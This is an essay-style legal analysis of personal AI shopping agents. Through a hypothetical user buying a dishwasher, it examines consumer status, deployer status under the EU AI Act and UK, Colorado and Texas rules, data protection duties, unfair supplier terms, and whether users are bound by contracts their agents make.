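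Under the AI Act, the studio machine raises the same problem as the desk Maya uses for work and private letters. Whether she is a deployer depends on whether a court reads "purely" into the definition. Data protection law supports that stricter reading. A recital to the GDPR describes household activity as having "no connection to a professional or commercial activity", and thirty per cent of the coffee cups is enough to make a connection.

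Finally, the agent finds ten discounted dishwashers, and Maya buys them to resell. She is unlikely to count as a consumer under the jurisdiction rules, which require a purchase for the buyer's own private consumption. *Zabitoń* might help her under the law on unfair terms, since a wish to earn money does not by itself stop someone from being a consumer. But the CJEU viewed the Warsaw flat in that case as a way to consolidate the couple's private assets, and people rarely buy dishwashers for that purpose.

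She matches several of the *Kamenova* factors for being a trader, because she bought identical goods to resell at a profit. But she has no VAT registration for selling appliances and no special knowledge of them, and she may never do it again, so the case could go either way. If she counts as a trader, she must give her buyers the information and withdrawal rights that the role requires. Even then, she might still not be a deployer, because the European Commission's test requires economic benefit "on a regular basis", and one batch of dishwashers is not regular. The same test makes the tourist flat look professional, because its income is steady, even though it is small.

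### When scale stops meaning business

Several of the *Kamenova* factors were good evidence of a trade because they used to take a lot of work. Someone with 300 listings who answered every enquiry within a minute and changed the prices daily almost certainly had staff, or at least no other job. With an agent, Maya could do this while clearing her late aunt's house. The agent would take stills of the objects from a video she recorded, look up recent prices, write the listings and reply to everyone at once. Her selling would be organised and frequent and involve hundreds of objects, but it would have nothing to do with a trade.

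Regularity is also a poor sign of professional use. An agent might check every night whether any of Maya's old possessions have risen in price, and list those that have. It does this regularly because it is automated. The European Commission presumably had people in mind when it referred to regular economic benefit, since a person who sells regularly has to make a decision and some effort each time.

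Expertise is harder to apply because the cases treat it differently for buyers and sellers. Under *Schrems* and *Zabitoń*, it is irrelevant to whether someone is a consumer, so Maya remains one even if her agent has better information about the dishwasher market than the shop does. But a seller's superior knowledge counts towards classifying her as a trader. If that knowledge comes from her agent, it is unclear whose knowledge it is, and every user of the same agent would have it.

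Scale has become poor evidence of a commercial purpose, but it can still be evidence of an imbalance between buyer and seller. Recent ECL points out that the CJEU connected trader status to the protection of the weaker party. A person who buys the aunt's clock is dealing with a seller whose software has compared thousands of clocks, and may need protection whether or not the seller runs a business.

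A personal agent can also burden businesses when its user has no commercial purpose. Maya's agent could ask 400 shops for a quote on one dishwasher and haggle with each of them. She would still count as a consumer under every test in the table, because she is buying a single dishwasher for her kitchen. But if many customers have such agents and a shop's human employee spends ten minutes on each enquiry, the shop has a problem that classifying Maya as a consumer does not address.

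### The American rule on ticket bots

The US law aimed at software that buys up tickets applies whether the buyer is a business or a fan. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 forbids anyone from circumventing, with or without a bot, a technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or keep its buying process in order. It also forbids selling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part in the circumvention, could control it, or knew or should have known about it. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

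The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act alongside state attorneys general, brought its first cases in 2021 against three ticket brokers in New York. The settlements imposed more than $31 million in penalties, but the brokers had to pay only about $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. In 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a broker in Maryland, alleging that it used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to get around purchase limits. All of these defendants were in the business of reselling tickets. The Act may apply to anyone, but a regulator with limited staff will usually pursue the largest offenders, which tend to be businesses.

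The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive contains a similar ban, but it covers only traders who resell tickets to consumers. If Maya's agent evaded a limit of four tickets per customer and bought ten for her and nine friends, she could be liable in the United States but would fall outside the EU ban. If she resold the tickets, whether the EU ban covered her would depend on the *Kamenova* factors.

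A shop selling discounted dishwashers could post a limit of two per household, and a law like the BOTS Act could forbid agents to evade it. Nobody would then need to know why Maya wanted ten. But this approach works for tickets because the seller can state the limit in advance and the wrong is getting around it. Legislatures would have to identify each harmful practice separately, and Congress passed the BOTS Act only after ticket bots had become a familiar nuisance. A rule on purchase limits would also not protect the applicants when Maya's agent screens nannies.

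### Purpose, scale or effect

A test based on purpose fits the AI Act's wording best, because "non-professional" describes why someone is doing something. Maya usually knows whether she wants a dishwasher for her home or her studio. Fabiano sees the exemption as directing attention to organisational and professional settings, where imbalances of power are greatest, which is a plausible reason for exempting Maya. Agents may even make purpose easier to prove, because users tend to state it in their instructions and a log could preserve it, whereas Gruber never wrote his purpose down.

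The main objection is that the counterparty cannot tell what the purchase is for. The German tile company did not know how much of the farm building was residential, and a shop that receives an order from Maya's agent knows even less. Her log helps a court two years later but not the shop on the day of the sale. If agents had to declare a purpose, users could tell them to declare whichever one suited them.

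Scale is much easier to observe. A platform can count listings and sales, and a fixed threshold lets everyone know whether they count as professional. EU tax law already has a threshold for reporting: platforms need not report a person who sells goods fewer than 30 times a year for no more than 2,000 euros in total. A few mistaken classifications are tolerable in tax reporting. But if professional use depended on the number of sales, Maya could be classed as a professional for clearing her aunt's house, while a dealer who sells three expensive watches a year would not be. Agents make both errors more likely because they can make many sales for someone who isn't running a business, and can also split a business among many small accounts.

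A test based on the effect on others best fits the purpose of deployer duties. A nanny whom Maya's agent rejects loses out on a job, and it matters little to her that the employer is a household. *Ryneš* shows that EU courts can apply such a test even to a private person with a sympathetic motive. The objection is that an agent that does business always affects somebody, so the exemption might cover almost nothing. The CJEU avoided this result in data protection by treating ordinary correspondence as private, but it could rely on a recital that lists correspondence as a personal activity, and the AI Act has no equivalent.

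This objection is weaker for the AI Act than it first appears, because Maya would have almost no obligations under the Act for the dishwasher purchase even without the exemption. A narrower exemption would matter mainly to people such as the nanny applicants or a salesperson whose voice the agent analyses for emotion, and they have a good claim to know what is happening. Courts could narrow the exemption somewhat by following the CJEU's narrow reading of "purely personal" in *Ryneš*. But hiring a nanny for one's own child is non-professional in the ordinary sense, and the Act's definition of a deployer does not contain the word "purely". The EU would have to amend the Act to protect the applicants reliably.

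## When is the company that supplies the agent the deployer?

Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a personal agent is usually its provider, not its deployer, because the agent serves the user's purposes. UK regulators use "deploy" more loosely, in a sense that very probably covers the supplier. But the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so "deployer" is not a legal status there. UK law assigns duties to other roles, such as trader or data controller, and a supplier can hold those roles whether or not it is called a deployer.

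### What British regulators mean by "deploy"

On 30 October 2026, the four members of the DRCF, the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom), published a joint statement on personal agents. In the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), they say that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of "organisations that deploy it".

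Maya is not an organisation, so the phrase excludes her even without a personal-use exemption. Which organisations it includes is less clear. When Maya's agent haggles with the shop's sales agent, the shop has clearly deployed an agent. The supplier of Maya's agent has released it to the public, but Maya sets it to work.

Some earlier British material suggests that only the shop is the deployer. In its March foresight paper, the DRCF illustrates the regulators' powers with a large retailer that deploys a customer assistant to recommend products, book deliveries and start refunds. It also expects "downstream deployers" to oversee a system while it operates, and "system providers" to adapt safety tools to the system's context. Under this division, Meta would seem to be a system provider. However, the paper is not a statement of policy, and its retail assistant does not search or compare other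 shops' websites, which is much of what a personal agent does.

The regulators issued the joint statement because they expect more people in the UK to use personal agents. If shops were the only deployers, the statement's passage on responsibility would leave out the companies whose products prompted the statement. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, reads the statement as a reminder that the law applies "not least to those offering them to consumers".

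The regulators' later publications also support counting the supplier as a deployer. On 16 November they wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers, setting out, according to the DRCF (2026), what they expect of firms "bringing these products to market". The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published a week later, is addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to "develop and deploy" agentic products. A social media platform that offers an agent to its members is a supplier, so the FCA evidently thinks a supplier can be a deployer.

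The phrase therefore very probably covers both companies, each for its own agent. It would not make Meta responsible for a false claim by the shop's sales agent, or the shop responsible when Maya's agent misreads a measurement.

A British supplier's duties depend on the particular law, and none of the rules described here depends on who "deployed" the agent. An agent that searches several shops' websites might count as a search service under the Online Safety Act. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content, such as fraud. The DRCF raises this possibility even for the retailer's assistant, though it says the answer depends on the facts. If an agent recommends store credit or insurance, the company behind it may need the FCA's authorisation and may also fall under the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes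 for their customers.

### The changes to Muse's terms

The CMA's statement on the UK launch of Muse is more direct, because it concerns one product and its supplier. The CMA says suppliers will always know far more than their customers about how an agent works and where it may fail, so suppliers must understand those risks and act on them. They must also tell users what could happen if they give the agent more access or autonomy, and make both easy to change. The terms and conditions must match the marketing and should not contain "surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies".

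The CMA discussed Muse with Meta for several weeks before the launch, and Meta then changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA has not said which terms changed or how they were worded before. It has not approved the new terms, and its discussions with Meta continue. Another supplier can infer that the CMA reads these terms closely, but not which wording would satisfy it.

The CMA also encourages customers to check their settings regularly and choose permissions according to the risks they are prepared to accept. This is advice to be careful, not a ruling on who pays when something goes wrong. A supplier that cited it in a dispute with someone like Maya, who let her agent pay without asking, would be reading too much into it. The CMA holds the supplier responsible for explaining what the settings do.

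### The agent as an employee

Eight months earlier, the CMA had published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance for businesses that use agents with their customers. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for what its agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or provides the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate the consumers affected.

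The law firm Cooley (2026) reads the guidance as making the business that deploys the agent legally responsible, not the company that designed or trained the underlying model. Cooley is right about the deploying business, but the CMA did not say that the builder is free of responsibility. It told businesses that they cannot escape responsibility by blaming whoever built the agent. A model developer that never deals with consumers may face little risk under consumer law, but Meta both develops the model behind Muse and offers Muse to the public.

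The comparison with an employee fits the shop well. A shop trains its sales staff, decides what discounts they may offer, and corrects their mistakes. The CMA similarly says that a business should test an agent before use, have someone with suitable experience review its exchanges with customers, and quickly refine its prompts if, for example, it overlooks the shop's extended returns period. The shop also profits from the agent's sales and can spread the cost of an occasional mistake over many customers.

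Maya can change the task, lower the price limit or stop using the agent, but she cannot retrain it, test it on a thousand purchases or see how it has performed for other people. If it gets the width of the gap under her counter wrong, she may not find out until the dishwasher arrives on Thursday.

The comparison also assumes duties that Maya does not have. The CMA's guidance covers what traders owe to consumers, and Maya is the consumer, so her agent has no consumer-law duty to the shop. She may still owe the shop the price under contract and agency law, whether or not she is treated as an employer.

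On Maya's side, the supplier is more like an employer than Maya is. Suppose a company sends a worker to a customer's home. The customer says what she wants done, while the company chooses and trains the worker and can withdraw them. The supplier of an agent has a similar role, though Maya can instruct her agent far more freely than a customer can instruct someone else's employee. If she got around the supplier's safeguards and told the agent to lie to the shop, the supplier could fairly object to being blamed.

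A business runs the agent in every example in the CMA's guidance, but one example resembles a personal agent. It is a comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want, then finds and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The business should disclose how much of the market the agent has searched, how it ranks the results and whether it has links with the sellers. If such an agent could also pay, it would do nearly everything that Maya's does.

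The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers*, a separate publication, deals with personal agents directly. According to the law firm Ashurst, its main example is an agent that monitors prices, negotiates, switches providers and buys things on a consumer's behalf. The risks include hidden incentives and mistaken decisions to switch. Ashurst lists "taking accountability (including liability) for the agent's actions" among the safeguards the CMA suggests.

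This is the clearest sign that the CMA wants suppliers to be responsible for personal agents. Ashurst describes these as risks for "businesses using agents", although the agent in the example works for a consumer. However, a suggested safeguard does not establish liability, and it is unclear from Ashurst's summary whether the business would be liable to the consumer, the shop or both.

Much of what British officials say is similarly ambiguous. DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026) reports that Karen Croxson of the CMA said at an event in Parliament in June that businesses remain responsible for what "their AI agents say and do". That phrase plainly covers a shop's own sales agent. It is less clear whether it covers Muse, which is Meta's product, because a user would probably call Muse her agent, and the shop might also call it hers.

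### Colorado and Texas

American states that use the word "deployer" have their own definitions of it. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, defined a deployer as a person doing business in the state who deploys a high-risk AI system, and it defined "deploy" as "use." A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision in an area such as employment, housing, lending or insurance.

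If Maya lived in Denver, her dishwasher purchase would fail two parts of this definition, because she is not doing business and buying a dishwasher is not a consequential decision. Hiring a nanny is an employment decision, but a parent who hires one for her own children is probably not "doing business". So Colorado reached roughly the same result as the EU without an exemption for personal use. The legislature postponed the Act in 2025 and later debated replacing it, so the 2024 definition is a better guide to how lawmakers approached the problem than to anyone's current duties.

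The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, defines a deployer more broadly, as a person who deploys an AI system for use in Texas. The definition does not require the person to be doing business and has no exception for private purposes, so on a literal reading it could cover a private individual. She could reply that she only uses the agent and that the supplier deploys it, since the supplier makes it available "for use" in Texas.

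The answer would rarely matter to her. For private parties, the Texas Act mostly prohibits deliberate misuse, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group or to incite someone to commit a crime. If a parent told her agent to reject nannies of a particular ethnicity, the discrimination ban might apply to her, but only if another law already made that discrimination illegal. That ban would not require her to supervise the agent or tell applicants about it.

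| Text | Who deploys | Maya, buying privately | Her agent's supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whoever uses AI under their authority, except in a personal non-professional activity | No | Usually not |
| UK joint statement | "Organisations" | No | Very probably |
| Colorado's Act, as passed in 2024 | A person doing business in the state who uses a high-risk system | No | Only if it uses a high-risk system itself |
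| Texas Act | A person who deploys AI for use in the state | Possibly | Probably |

A company that offers the same agent in all four places could be a deployer in some and not in others.

### Other people's data

Personal agents also handle information about people who never agreed to use one. If Maya has her agent screen nannies, it reads their CVs and references and perhaps their messages about illness or family. Data protection law in the EU and the UK places most duties on the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a processor, who handles the data on a controller's behalf.

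Maya decides why the agent reads the CVs, which would normally make her a controller. The household exemption may free her from a controller's duties, but this is not certain because the CJEU read the exemption narrowly in *Ryneš*. Her exemption would not cover the supplier, since a recital to the GDPR says the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for other people's household activities. The supplier must therefore keep the CVs secure even if Maya has no legal duty to do so. The AI Act's deployer rules do not give the applicants a second responsible party in this way.

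It is harder to say whether the supplier is a controller or a processor. If it only stores and sorts the CVs as Maya instructs, it looks like a processor. If it also uses them to improve its model, it has chosen its own purpose and is a controller for that use. Many cases will fall between the two, because the supplier often decides how long the agent remembers things and which outside tools receive the data.

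The ICO considers organisations responsible for the data protection compliance of agents that they "develop, deploy or integrate in their systems and processes". This covers a supplier whether or not it is a deployer. The ICO also admits that it can be hard to tell who is a controller and who is a processor along an agent's supply chain. SCL's *When AI Acts* explains that this is because different organisations may supply the model, the software that coordinates its steps, the tools and the data sources. Some of them might be joint controllers, meaning that they jointly decide why and how to use the data.

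Negotiations between agents complicate this further. The DRCF warns that when agents combine datasets without human involvement, organisations may struggle to establish who controls the combined data. Consumers may not know whom to contact either. If a nanny agency's agent sends Maya's agent a file with a mistake about a candidate, the candidate may have to ask the agency, Maya and Maya's supplier before anyone corrects it.

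Nobody can hold the agent itself responsible. The ICO says in *Data protection and privacy risks* that agents are not legal entities and that nobody should treat them as such, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. According to NAVEX, which sells compliance software, the ICO also thinks it is generally unsuitable to give end users "sole responsibility" for an agent's governance framework, and expects suppliers to practise good governance before they sell a system. This concerns how organisations should manage agents and does not decide who the controller is, but it fits the same view of who has the knowledge and the means to prevent harm.

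Two ordinary duties are hard to apply to a personal agent. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO wants organisations to identify themselves as the supplier and explain how and why they use people's data. A supplier can easily tell Maya this when she signs up, but it may not know that a nanny's CV has arrived in her inbox, and so may be unable to tell the nanny. UK law also requires meaningful human involvement in some automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and rejecting a job application could well be one. If the agent rejects an applicant before Maya has looked at the CV, and the household exemption covers Maya, it is unclear which human should have been involved. Having the supplier's staff read the CVs would create a new privacy problem.

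When Maya uses the agent for her translation business, she is the controller of her clients' data and the household exemption does not apply. The supplier is probably her processor for most purposes. The GDPR requires a contract between a controller and its processor that sets out what the processor may do with the data. The consumer version's terms may not meet this requirement, so Maya could be breaking data protection law just by using that version for work.

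### What a supplier's terms can shift

A supplier may try to avoid these uncertainties by having its users agree that they are responsible for whatever the agent does. Such a term can settle only whether Maya or the supplier pays, and only if it is fair. It cannot make Maya the deployer under the AI Act, because that depends on who uses the system and for what purpose. It also cannot protect the supplier from a regulator's fine or determine what Maya owes the shop, which is not a party to her contract with the supplier.

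The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive and the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 use almost the same test. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally stands. In *Aziz* (2013), the CJEU suggested asking whether a trader who dealt fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations.

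Suppose the terms make Maya responsible for her agent's actions. If she mistakenly typed 700 euros instead of 600 and the agent spent 690, she would probably have agreed in advance to bear the consequences, since the mistake was hers. But if she set a limit of 600 euros and the agent spent 640 because of a fault in the supplier's software, she is unlikely to have agreed to pay for that, since only the supplier could have prevented the overspend. A term that covers both situations is at serious risk of being unfair. It might also be one of the "surprises" that the CMA warned about, particularly if the advertising promised that the agent would stay within her budget.

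An indemnity, in which the user promises to cover the supplier's own losses, is harder to defend. If a shop sued the supplier over something the agent did, Maya could end up paying a large company's legal costs for a fault she could neither see nor correct. An indemnity limited to deliberate misuse, such as faking a photograph to get a refund, would be much easier to defend.

Suppliers also cap what they will pay. OpenAI's general terms of December 2024, for instance, limited its liability to $100 or the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. Under such a cap, someone who used an agent for free could recover at most $100 towards a 640-euro dishwasher that did not fit. A subscriber paying 20 euros a month could recover up to 240 euros.

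Such caps are more secure in the United States than in Europe. If a customer in the UK pays for a service, the supplier cannot exclude its duty to perform the service with reasonable care and skill, and cannot set the cap below the price paid. A higher cap must still pass the fairness test. A court might accept a moderate cap for a cheap service that can cause large losses, because the supplier would otherwise have to charge everyone more. It would probably be less willing to accept a $100 cap for a product marketed mainly for its ability to spend hundreds of euros at a time.

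Most people use Muse free, which weakens some of these protections. The UK's statutory rights on the quality of digital content mostly depend on the consumer having paid. The EU's Digital Content Directive also covers many contracts in which the consumer provides personal data instead of money. The fairness of the terms is a separate matter, and the DRCF gives terms on handing over data for "free" services as an example of what the CMA might investigate. The CMA can also decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law, fine it and obtain redress for consumers, so nobody would have to sue over 40 euros to get a bad term removed.

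OpenAI and Anthropic both have separate terms for business customers, and a supplier may restrict its consumer product to private use. This restriction seems fair, because a company can reasonably price a product for households. But if Maya asks her agent to chase one unpaid translation invoice, the supplier might argue that she has broken the terms and lost her protection as a consumer.

That argument would probably fail. Under the reasoning in *Schrems*, she would still be a consumer if she used the agent for a few business tasks, and a contract cannot change that by declaring her a business. Under UK law, she is a consumer if she is acting "wholly or mainly" outside her trade, and the trader has to prove that she is not. But if she used the agent mostly for translation work, she would lose the protection of the consumer fairness test and have to rely on the weaker protections for small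 businesses.

Successfully challenging an unfair term would remove the supplier's defence, but Maya would still need a claim against the supplier to get her money back. She could claim, for example, that it had advertised a spending limit that did not work or had failed to use reasonable care.

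## Is a person bound by what their agent agrees to?

A person is usually bound by what their agent agrees to, even if they are not its deployer. Liability under a contract depends on whose act the agreement was, and the main legal texts treat an agent's acceptance as the act of the person using it. The user may be able to get out of the deal if the other side knew, or perhaps should have known, that the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized.

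Suppose Maya again tells her agent to spend at most 600 euros on a dishwasher, and this time it agrees to buy a premium model for 1,100 euros. The price is normal for that model, and the shop does not know her limit. If she is bound, she owes the shop 1,100 euros, subject to any consumer right to cancel. Whether she can then recover money from the agent's supplier is a separate question.

The AI Act's personal-use exemption does not release private users from purchases their agents make. If it did, no shop could safely sell to a personal agent. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says that contractual responsibility for AI agents in the EU generally rests with the "deploying entity". That term must be broader than the Act's "deployer", which excludes personal use, if it is to cover private buyers.

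### The agent as a tool

On the simpler of the two main theories, an agent is a tool, so its acts are the acts of whoever uses it. A passenger who buys a train ticket from a machine has a contract with the railway company, even though none of the company's employees knew about the sale. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US agency law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, likewise treats a program as an instrument of its user, who is responsible for a malfunction even if nobody foresaw it.

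On this theory, Maya owes the shop 1,100 euros. Her limit was an instruction to her own tool, and nobody told the shop about it. This rule lets shops accept orders without investigating what customers told their software, and it gives users a reason to choose and supervise their agents carefully.

The weakness of the theory is that the user may have little control over the tool, unlike someone who makes a mistake with a pen. Maya cannot see how her agent weighs a price limit against good reviews, and the supplier can change this overnight.

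### Borrowing the law of agency

The other theory applies agency law by analogy, so Maya is bound only by what her agent had authority to agree to. She gave it actual authority to spend up to 600 euros. To hold her to 1,100, the shop would have to show apparent authority, meaning that something Maya did led the shop to reasonably believe her agent was allowed to spend that much. The agent's own assurances would not be enough.

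Maya gave the agent her name, her address and a card, and let it deal with shops unsupervised. An 1,100-euro dishwasher is also an ordinary household purchase. When a human agent appears to have the usual authority for a job, private limits on that authority generally do not protect the principal. A court that applied this rule to AI agents would probably hold Maya to the deal, though perhaps not if the price were 9,000 euros.

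The analogy works less well if the agent just filled in the shop's order form, because the shop then thought it was dealing with Maya herself and had no belief about anyone's authority. A court might still hold her to the order because she let software act in her name, but that reasoning is close to the tool theory.

Agency law is more helpful when software misreads an instruction. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the US law firm Proskauer, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and gets 101 two-packs. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants. Software may not have beliefs, but a court can ask how a sensible human assistant would have understood the request, and such an assistant would not have ordered 202 boxes.

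The standard objection is that software cannot legally be an agent. Under the Restatement, an agent must be a person who consents to act for the principal and under her control. The agent then owes her duties, including loyalty. Software is not a legal person, so it can neither consent nor owe duties, and the Restatement expressly excludes computer programs.

Even so, some scholars would apply agency law to AI agents, including Samir Chopra and Laurence White in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They argue that apparent authority doesn't require the agent to have a mind, because it concerns the principal and the third party, while consent and loyalty concern the principal and the agent. Roman law also provides a precedent, since slaves had no legal personality but could in some circumstances make contracts that bound their masters.

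This is a good answer for the contract between Maya and the shop, but it leaves a gap if she is not bound. A shop can normally claim compensation from a human agent who exceeded their authority. Courts cannot impose damages on software, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out, so the shop would need a claim against someone else, most likely the supplier.

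Another answer to the objection is to treat the supplier as Maya's agent and the software as the supplier's tool. A company is a legal person and can consent to act for her. If a concierge company promises to buy her a dishwasher, ordinary agency law may well apply without any analogy. But the supplier of a consumer app is unlikely to accept that role. Proskauer found that the terms for early agentic devices generally disclaimed responsibility for the devices' actions and required users to cover claims arising from their use.

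Agency law can also bind Maya after the agent has bought the dishwasher. If she learns what it cost and keeps using it without complaint, she may have ratified the purchase, which has the same effect as authorising it beforehand.

### The American statutes

American legislation mostly follows the tool theory. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. The exception is New York, whose statute on electronic signatures does not mention electronic agents.

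UETA defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without human review. Under section 14, two such agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*). An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human, such as a shop employee. Maya therefore cannot argue that there is no contract merely because no human agreed to 1,100 euros.

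Section 14 removes that objection, but it doesn't establish that the order was Maya's. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and UETA's official comments count the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. Their example is a computer that its owner has programmed to reorder stock when supplies run low. The drafters foresaw that software might one day learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions. They left courts to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly, but didn't say whether the user would then be less responsible.

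The comments also trace the intention needed for a contract to the "programming and use" of the machine. Proskauer sees a difficulty with this, because the person who programs an AI agent is not the person who uses it, and the two may want different things. A supplier might design Maya's agent to favour a partner's shop. If that is why the agent chose the 1,100-euro machine, it is less convincing to say that the intention was hers. Proskauer doubts that a modest conflict would shift responsibility to the supplier but thinks a larger one might raise harder questions.

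The federal E-SIGN Act, which covers interstate and foreign commerce, similarly prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it. But the agent's action must be "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and the Act contains no test for this, so a court would have to look to UETA or general contract and agency law. A user could argue that a purchase beyond her agent's authority is not attributable to her. The Fashion Law's *Agentic AI Is Reshaping Commerce. Is the Law Ready?* predicts that courts will draw on doctrines of both automated contracting and delegated authority.

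### Undoing an error when both sides use agents

Section 10 of UETA lets people undo some errors. If Maya ordered by hand and typed 11 dishwashers instead of 1, she could cancel if the shop's website had given her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She would have to tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and have received no benefit from them. The shop's terms cannot take this right away, but the shop can avoid such cancellations by showing customers a confirmation page.

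This right is of little use when both sides use agents. It covers errors an individual makes while dealing with the other side's electronic agent, and Maya made no error. The comments treat an agent's own error as a system error, which this part of section 10 does not cover. Even if she had mistyped the limit, she would have been dealing with her own agent, not the shop's. By delegating the purchase, she loses a protection she would have had if she had shopped herself.

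Another part of section 10 may be more useful. If the parties agreed to use a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it too. This covers both machine and human errors. For example, a commerce protocol might require the buyer's agent to send a payment mandate with every order and the shop's software to compare the two. If the shop skipped the comparison, Maya could argue that she is not bound by an order that didn't match her mandate.

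The shop could reply that no transmission error occurred, because it received exactly the order her agent sent. The comments support that reply by limiting section 10 to errors in transmission between the parties, but they also help her, because their example is a buyer who orders 100 widgets and whose own computer system changes the number to 1,000.

If section 10 does not help, the ordinary law of mistake applies. In the United States, a party who made a serious mistake can often escape the contract if the other side had reason to know of it, unless the mistaken party bore the risk. The shop had no reason to know of Maya's limit. The shop could also argue that she bore the risk because she let the agent pay without asking her.

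### The UN's model law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model laws for international trade, adopted a more recent text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December, and UNCITRAL (2025) has published it with a guide for legislators. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. A separate Commonwealth model law aims to make enactment easier for Commonwealth countries, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

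UNCITRAL also regards software as a tool. It avoided the word "autonomous" so as not to suggest that a system has a will of its own. But in its earlier texts, it assumed that each party ran its own system or had someone run it for them. In the new one, it also allows for services that a third party operates and the user can barely control.

Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions, for instance by accepting a platform's rules. Otherwise, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operation, who benefited, the type of contract, and the usual practices of the parties or their trade.

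So who deployed the agent can matter to the contract, but only as one factor among several, and the AI Act's exemption is irrelevant to that question. Maya's supplier controls much of how the agent operates. But Maya started the agent, set the task and will get the dishwasher, so the order is very probably hers. An unexpected result is not by itself a reason to attribute the order to someone else. Article 7 does not displace agency law, however, and the model law leaves open any claim Maya has against the supplier.

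Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the shop could not rely on the order if Maya could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew or should have known that she did not expect it. The price was normal and the shop had no sign of her limit, so the second condition would not be met.

Even the first condition is less certain than it seems, because a court may consider what information Maya had about how the system works. She set a limit to prevent such a purchase, but if the supplier had warned her that the agent sometimes exceeds budgets, the shop could argue that she should have expected it. British regulators want suppliers to give this kind of warning, which could therefore weaken a user's case against the shop. The guide recognises, though, that users may not easily understand such information.

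### The European rules for consumers

The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that proposes legal reforms, has drafted rules specifically for consumers. Its fellows adopted them on 15 April 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). These rules are not binding law either.

*ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* summarises a seminar at which Marie Jull Sørensen, one of the drafters, explained the European Law Institute's model rules on digital assistants. The rules separate a consumer's contract with the supplier of her assistant from her contract with a business that sells her something through it. Article 22 limits the extent to which the assistant's actions count as the consumer's own, so she need not be bound by everything it does. This limit is part of the main rules, whereas UNCITRAL made its equivalent optional.

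To keep the consumer in control, Article 6 requires the supplier to give her a way to confirm or object to what the assistant is doing, or to let her opt out entirely. If Maya had seen "1,100 euros" on a confirmation screen, she would probably have stopped the purchase. If she had approved it without reading, she could hardly claim that the agent exceeded its authority. Proskauer expects that people who grow used to their agents may start approving purchases without reading the details.

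### A mistake between two algorithms

Courts have rarely had to decide whether a mistake undoes a contract between two automated systems. The best-known case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off the market prices its systems relied on. B2C2, a company that traded there automatically, had programmed a fallback price of ten bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software accepted that price when it closed the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed funds. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

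Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. Quoine had argued that the trades were void because of the customers' mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that under Singapore's common law, one party's mistake makes a contract void if it concerns a fundamental term and the other party actually knows about it. But nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades happened.

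The court therefore considered what B2C2's programmer knew, because such an algorithm generally does only what its programmer set it to do. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the programmer must have known, or had reason to know, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and must have acted to take advantage of this. The court considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the contract was formed, and the defence failed.

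According to the Asia Law Network, the court also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform worked, not about a term of the contract. Maya, similarly, wrongly believed that her agent would stay within her limit. She had no false belief about the price of the premium dishwasher, because she did not know that the agent was buying it. A court following *Quoine* might treat her mistake as one about how software works and hold her to the contract.

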